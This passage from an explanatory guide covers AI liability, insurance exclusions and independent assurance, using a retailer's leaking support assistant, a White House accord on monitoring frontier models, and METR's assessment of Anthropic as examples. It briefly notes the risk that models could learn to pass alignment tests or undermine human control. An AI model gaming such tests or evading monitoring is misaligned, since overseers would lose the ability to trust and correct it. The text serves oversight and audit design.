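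The limits may be fair. A firm that earns $25,000 for a test can't sensibly insure the retailer's whole business, and if it had to, it would charge far more or refuse difficult work. The builder has a weaker case for a low limit on data leaks, because it controls the checks that prevent them. The retailer could accept the general limit and negotiate a higher one for leaks of personal data.

| Term | What the retailer should ask for | What could still go wrong |
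|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The builder repays losses caused by its tools, including legal costs | The builder disputes the cause or runs out of money |
| Liability cap | A separate, higher limit for leaks of personal data | A large leak still exceeds it |
| Right to test | Permission for the retailer and its testers to attack the assistant and the model inside it | The developer withholds the access needed to explain a failure |
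| Notice of model changes | Sixty days' notice, with the old version available until the retailer has tested the new one | An urgent security repair can't wait sixty days |

The wording of an indemnity matters as much as its size. If the developer promises to cover "defects in the model", it will probably refuse to pay for a fault in the delivery tool. The builder may reply that a better model would have withheld the address. The retailer can avoid some of this dispute by making the builder responsible for every tool it connects, whatever the model does with the tool's output.

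The director should reconsider their decision when the model version changes, and needs notice of the change to do so. Giving that notice takes little effort. For an urgent repair, the contract could allow shorter notice if the retailer can switch off refunds and address lookups in the meantime.

*Mobley* has made such terms more pressing for employers. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, advises employers to review what vendors promise about bias testing, who indemnifies whom, and whether the employer may audit the vendor. SGR Law, in *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*, expects the case to make disputes over indemnities more likely, and notes that the court ordered Workday to hand over its customer list.

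Red-team reports often include disclaimers too. A statement such as "this report does not guarantee that the system is secure" is accurate. A disclaimer that only the client may rely on the report is more significant, because it could weaken a claim by an investor who read the report. The customer, however, never read the report and so did not rely on it.

A disclaimer should not excuse the testing firm for misreporting what it did. If the firm reports 3,000 attacks but sent only 300, the retailer has paid for work it did not receive. The contract should therefore require an accurate record of what the firm tested, even if the firm accepts no liability for flaws that a competent test could miss. The retailer should also refuse any term that lets the firm remove its list of untested areas from the final report.

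### How insurers treat AI risk

Many business insurance policies used not to mention AI, so a firm could argue that its ordinary cover included harm caused by a chatbot. The law firm Fenwick compares this with the early years of cyber risk, when insurers first faced claims under policies that did not mention it, then added exclusions and sold separate cyber cover.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI, according to Carrier Management (2026). In standard US policies, personal and advertising injury includes publishing material that violates someone's privacy. The exclusion could therefore apply to the leaked address, although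 many general policies already exclude data breaches.

The definition quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers any machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", including text, so the retailer's assistant qualifies. An insurer might also try to apply the exclusion to an injury in which the assistant played only a small part, since the wording covers harm "arising out of" generative AI.

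It is less clear how many policies contain these exclusions. In July 2026, insurers were increasingly asking US state regulators for permission to use them, but Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that adoption might remain unknown until policies came up for renewal. One specialist it quoted expected some version of the exclusions to spread quickly to most kinds of cover. By August, commercial insurers had moved from "discussing to implementing" exclusions, according to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*.

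The retailer should ask its insurer in writing whether the general policy has an AI exclusion and whether the cyber policy covers a leak by the assistant, and it should answer the insurer's own questions accurately. If it knows that nobody has tested delivery updates but tells the insurer there are no untested areas, the insurer may later refuse to pay. General liability cover won't pay for bad refunds, because the retailer loses its own money and no outsider has a claim against it.

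Under the Product Liability Directive, a party that takes over an injured person's claim can pursue the liable firms. If the customer's health insurer paid for her treatment, it might therefore be able to recover the money from the retailer or the builder.

### Who should bear a risk that nobody knew about

One proposal is to hold the party best able to prevent the harm liable for it, which gives that party a reason to prevent it. Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* reports that the Munich court reasoned partly in this way, noting that only Google could change the algorithm. The rule works well for the missing check, which the builder could have added in an afternoon.

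Holding the firm best placed to prevent a failure responsible for it works badly when nobody foresaw the failure. Until the failure happens, no one can say which firm that is, so the rule gives no particular firm a reason to look for the problem. Afterwards, prevention seems easy. The developer could have trained the model differently, the builder could have restricted the tool, and the retailer could have kept addresses out of reach. The three might argue for years about who is responsible while the victim waits for an answer.

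Another answer is to hold liable whoever runs the system and profits from it. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcome the Munich ruling as the kind of accountability AI needs. The court had described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". This rule is easy for the victim to use, since she already knows which shop leaked her address. It is also fair for a retailer that saves money on call-centre staff to use some of it to compensate people the assistant harms.

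The retailer can't inspect or retrain the licensed model, so making it pay for the model's hidden faults may not make the model safer. A small shop could even go bankrupt over a fault that thousands of other shops share. The retailer can still choose a better supplier or give the assistant less data. This is a good argument for making it pay in the case of the address, because "your parcel arrives on Tuesday" would have been enough. The argument is weaker if every model on the market has the same undiscovered weakness.

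Firms could instead pay into a shared fund that compensates victims without first deciding who was at fault. The Product Liability Directive lets EU countries use such schemes, preferably not publicly funded, when no firm can be held liable or the liable firms are insolvent. A fund would compensate people harmed by undiscoverable flaws, which the other two rules handle poorly.

A fund for unknown risks would make careful firms subsidise careless ones. A retailer whose assistant can read every customer's record might pay the same as one whose assistant can read none, and the fund would have no claims history to set fairer rates with. It could charge according to what a system can reach, such as the number of customer records, and recover money from any firm later found to have been careless. Neither measure would fully restore the incentive to be careful.

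The three approaches can apply in sequence. The retailer would pay the customer her $6,000 promptly, because it is the company she knows how to reach. It would then recover most of the money from the builder, which left out the check, and bear a share of the loss because the director had the appendix and launched anyway. The fund would pay only if both companies were insolvent or if nobody could have discovered the fault.

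## Obtaining independent assurance

The customer whose address leaked couldn't have known that nobody had tested delivery updates. The testing firm knew, but it had told only the retailer. An independent assessor, who gains nothing from the launch, can examine evidence that outsiders can't see and give them an opinion based on it.

An independent reviewer's opinion is especially useful when a company's public claims are accurate but incomplete. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a less certain estimate. The central figure was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. Readers could not have learned this from the public report. METR,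 which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Suppose again that the retailer built the assistant itself. The 90-day approval for Build 17 is about to expire, and the board wants an outside opinion before the operations director decides whether to sign a new memo.

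### Four tests of independence

The board should first ask who pays the assessor. If the retailer does, the assessor has an incentive to please it. A fixed fee, due whatever the report concludes, weakens that incentive, but the assessor may still hope for next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues devote an appendix to the risks of "auditee pays" arrangements and the alternatives to them. The retailer's insurer could pay instead, though it might benefit from a negative report that justified a higher premium. Whoever pays, the assessor should disclose what else it sells to the retailer, and it should not assess refund checks that it designed.

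The board should also ask who sets the scope of the assessment, because a company can get a favourable report by leaving out the areas that worry it. The assessor should be free to add areas such as delivery updates, and the report should list any that the retailer refused to include.

Access limits what even a highly skilled assessor can conclude. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release but could not properly verify how well the final configuration of the model's safeguards worked. The public had to rely on OpenAI's word for that part, despite the involvement of a capable government body. The retailer's assessor needs the refund ledger, the staff approval records, the transcripts and the build that customers actually use.

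The retailer can reasonably correct factual errors and remove customers' addresses before publication, but it should not be able to suppress an unfavorable report or publish only the favorable parts. The contract should require that the full report go to the board and the director at the same time, and it should let the assessor object publicly if the retailer misquotes the report.

An assessor may have to give up some control over publication to get better access, since companies usually want confidentiality in return for showing their most sensitive records.

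### Standards for assessors

The standards in this field cover different activities, so a firm can be well qualified under one and have no experience of another.

| Standard | What it covers | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's system for managing AI | The retailer has policies, risk assessments and reviews, and follows them |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001 | The certifier's auditors know enough about AI to do the job |
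| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | The laboratory can run a named test competently |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | The body can examine something and judge whether it meets requirements |
| ISAE 3000 | Assurance engagements other than audits of past accounts | A particular claim holds up, judged by stated criteria |
| ISO/IEC 42119, draft part on red teaming | Red teaming of AI systems | Nothing until the final version exists |

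For a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor checks whether the retailer identifies its AI risks, gives them owners and reviews them, and looks for records that prove it. The auditor might never send the assistant a message, so the certificate does not show that the model resists attack, even if a supplier offers it as proof of security. The retailer could earn the certificate while the address leak was still open, provided that the leak was in the risk register with an owner and a plan. The certificate still has some value, because a company that cannot keep a risk register probably doesn't retest its repairs either.

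ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifiers. The retailer should check that a national accreditation body has confirmed its certifier's competence for this standard specifically, because an unaccredited firm can also issue what it calls a certificate.

ISO/IEC 17025 would suit the retailer's regression suite, which sends known attacks in a fixed way. Laboratories gain accreditation for particular tests, so the retailer should ask which tests the accreditation covers. Exploratory red teaming fits this standard less well, since the method changes with every reply. ISO/IEC 17020 leaves more room for professional judgement. Its 2012 edition sorts inspection bodies into three types, and only type A has to be independent of everyone involved with the item. The other two types can belong to a company that makes or uses what they inspect, so an accredited inspection body may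 not be an outsider.

Accountants often work under ISAE 3000, which offers two levels of assurance. For "reasonable assurance", the assessor gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion, such as "the refund controls operated effectively". For "limited assurance", the assessor does less work and reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the controls were ineffective. Both levels need suitable criteria. An assessor can give an opinion on "no automatic refund exceeded $30", but not on "the assistant is safe" until somebody defines "safe".

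The draft part of ISO/IEC 42119 could eventually give red teams a common method to report against. Drafts can change, so if a supplier claims to follow this one, the buyer should check its status in ISO's catalogue and ask which version the supplier used.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six AI developers and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. As Mascellino describes it, the accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

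1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers and receives their reports.

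This is close to the three lines model with a board above it, except that the third layer has to come from outside the company. The accord had no dates at first. On December 3, the White House announced these, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
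| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Auditors have no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if the report took two years.

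The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors would presumably apply. This could be useful if the auditors get to criticise the drafts, but an auditor who helps to write a standard is then partly checking their own work. The auditor's task isn't entirely clear either. The accord calls for an assessment of whether the controls work, whereas the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, has the auditor helping "to monitor model safety". Continuous monitoring would need far more staff and access than an annual check of controls.

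The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it allows that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding, but a company that missed a deadline would face no legal penalty under it, only embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure.

### Can anyone audit a frontier model yet?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent checks on the assessors' work.

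Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and stricter qualifications would probably bring it business and exclude some competitors. The gap in the accord is still real, and Desai accepts that assurance must remain affordable for small developers. The proposed remedy deserves more suspicion than the complaint, because an accreditation designed around cybersecurity firms might exclude the small research groups that know most about how models misbehave. Desai recognises that assessors need technical knowledge of models as well as auditing experience. A new joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC combines the two by pairing an established examination of controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

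Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, raises a deeper objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" the risk that people could lose control of AI. Companies do not make standard claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests. An "audit" is therefore mostly one expert's judgement, and Cotra would rather see companies publish the evidence so that many experts can argue about it.

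Cotra and Desai are each right about different claims. The retailer's claim that staff approve every refund above $30 is specific enough for an accountant to check this week. There are no agreed criteria for checking a claim that a model will not sabotage its developer's research, and accreditation would not supply them. The accord's first layer includes both kinds of claim. An auditor could assess whether the monitoring of test environments was switched on, but would find it much harder to assess whether a model is aligned.

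### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's recent assessment at Anthropic illustrates the four tests of independence. METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

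METR saw extensive information about Anthropic's models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes training metrics, computing power for each type of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to unreleased models, so it depended on Anthropic's own measurements of them.

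Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear goals and results that someone can grade. The team members would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the evidence is a composite of many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of method, and other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier models may have been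 better than their scores indicated, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

METR also estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. People who write code much faster may still have to wait for a training run, so the company as a whole speeds up much less. An outsider with no stake in the product is well placed to discount numbers like these.

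#### The missing evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

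Marking redactions is much better than hiding them, because readers at least know where the gaps are, but they still can't check the reasoning. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, who is now Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the material was commercially sensitive.

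Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers were unsure how to combine it. An outsider cannot tell whether the hidden evidence would make a figure of two more or less credible. One possible remedy is to let somebody with legal authority read everything, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

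| Question | METR at Anthropic | The retailer's assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for | The retailer, through a fixed fee |
| Who sets the scope? | METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests for evidence | The retailer proposes it, and the assessor can add to it |
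| What access? | Internal data and interviews, but no use of unreleased models | The ledger, approval records, transcripts and live build |
| Who controls publication? | METR published its main conclusions, and Anthropic could redact non-public information | The board gets the full report, and the public gets a short statement |

#### How independent is METR?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and METR's people are too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

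METR says on its website that donations fund its work and that it discloses any conflicts of interest it can't avoid. Its record also suggests that it doesn't go easy on Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

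Public disagreement of this kind makes METR's favourable findings more believable, but it does not address the rest of Gyges's argument. Two and a half people can examine only a small part of a company that size, and Anthropic could send METR away, which a bank cannot do with its government supervisors.

The access has since grown. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, Anthropic said it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like" access. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that the team has six members, with company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Most of the eleven-week assessment took place before this announcement, so its results are a poor guide to what evaluators can find under the new arrangement.

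Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. By its own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally. A large consultancy might not be financially independent if it also earns money by installing the models it evaluates.

METR has avoided the title the accord uses. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything. Its November report is an expert assessment of one question, the speed of research, so the retailer could not cite it as evidence that a Claude model resists prompt injection.

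### Routes in the EU, the UK and the United States

The EU's AI Act has the most formal system, called conformity assessment, but it often involves no outsider. For most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, Article 43 lets the provider assess its own system and sign the declaration, so a CE mark on a hiring tool usually means that the provider has checked its own work. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority. AI inside products such as medical devices follows the existing rules for those products, which often require a notified body too.

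Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers of the most capable general-purpose models agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and can't find anyone qualified. The second exception is realistic in a young market, but a developer could qualify for it by offering terms that good evaluators refuse. Neither the Act nor the Code would require the retailer to get an outside opinion on its support assistant.

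The UK has concentrated on building up the firms that could do this work. In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government counted more than 524 companies in the domestic AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. It projected that the market would grow to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to adopting AI came down. Independent third-party firms were a relatively small part of the market, so the count of 524 overstates how many outside firms a buyer could hire. The government favoured professional certification for individual assessors as an early step. The roadmap dates from the previous government, so firms should check which parts are still policy before relying on them.

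New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of automated hiring tools. Under its rules, auditors compare selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. A tool could do well on those comparisons and still treat older or disabled applicants unfairly. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* allege that kind of unfair treatment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites evidence that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

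California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits of the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which the state adopted a year later, instead requires large developers to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, so a developer could comply by reporting that it used none.

Some proposals would license "independent verification organizations" to certify models against particular requirements, while others would create one central testing body or place assessors inside the companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment would reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. It also notes that experts still disagree about which risks matter most and find it very hard to build tests that measure what they are meant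 to. A licensing scheme would therefore have to approve assessors before anyone could reliably tell which ones were good.

### Levels of assurance

The phrase "independently audited" could describe a week of testing or a year of work inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such audits. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

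The higher levels are so demanding because the assessor must allow for deception. An assessor who reads a spreadsheet supplied by the company must trust that nobody altered it. To avoid relying on that trust, the assessor would have to collect the data directly or compare it with records that the company could not easily fake. METR's assessment went deeper than a short test of one model, but it relied on data Anthropic supplied, so it was far from the highest level.

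The accord could use such a scale, because "hire an external auditor" could mean any of the levels. A published level would let a buyer see that one developer had commissioned a brief test and another had opened its records for months. But companies might advertise a high level as a safety rating, when it describes only how thoroughly the auditors looked and how little they took on trust, not what they found.

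Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for leading AI developers. A retailer with a $30 refund cap doesn't need auditors who assume that its managers are working together to deceive them.

### How to read an assurance statement

The retailer's board hires an accounting firm, which spends two weeks with the records and issues this statement:

> We examined whether the refund controls in the launch memo for Build 17 operated from September 1 to November 29, 2026. Our criteria were the memo's conditions: no automatic refund above $30, staff approval of every larger refund and every request with an uploaded file, and an engineer on call who could switch refunds off. We obtained reasonable assurance. In our opinion, the controls operated throughout the period, with one exception. On 22 nights, staff approved all the night's larger refunds within one minute, so we cannot conclude that anyone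 reviewed them. We did not attack the assistant, and we give no opinion on whether it resists attack. We did not examine telephone orders.

A named partner signs it for the firm. Readers can check six things:

| Part | The firm's answer | What a reader could get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The refund controls for Build 17 | The firm examined the controls, not the model |
| Criteria | The conditions in the launch memo | The firm did not judge whether $30 was a sensible cap |
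| Period | September 1 to November 29 | A new model installed on November 30 is outside it |
| Level of confidence | Reasonable assurance | This is a professional standard, not a probability such as 95% |
| Exclusions | Attacks on the assistant, and telephone orders | Silence about other areas doesn't mean that they passed |
| Signatory | A named partner, for the firm | The partner answers for the opinion, not for the launch |

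Accountants call this a qualified opinion, because it is favourable except for a stated problem. The contract should forbid selective quotation, because a retailer could otherwise mislead its customers by truthfully quoting only the words "the controls operated throughout the period".

The firm found the exception by looking at the times of the approval clicks, then confirmed it by asking the night shift. It had to choose its evidence carefully, because other checks could have missed the problem. Staff approve about 60 larger refunds a day, or 5,400 in the period. If the firm had drawn 60 of these at random and found an approval for each, up to about 5% of the rest, or more than 260 refunds, could still have lacked one. Having a program match all 5,400 refunds with the approval records would have been better, but even a perfect match would prove only that someone had clicked a button.

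The exception matters to the director's decision because the $17,000 estimate depended on staff catching fraud in the larger refunds. If nobody reads the requests at night, a fraud ring could ask for $200 instead of $30. Before signing a new memo, the director could hold the night's larger refunds until morning, which would delay honest customers' refunds by a few hours.

The board would also have to hire a red-teaming firm to get an opinion on whether the assistant resists attack. The smaller cap makes this affordable. At 100 hostile attempts a day and $30 each, losses stay under $20,000 a year if fewer than about 1.8% of attempts succeed. By the formula for clean runs, 163 independent attacks without a failure would support that limit at 95% confidence. The outside testers would have to devise the attacks separately, without copying the retailer's list.

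If all 163 attacks failed, the testers could conclude that attacks like theirs would probably cost the retailer less than its limit, but they could not conclude this about other kinds of attack.
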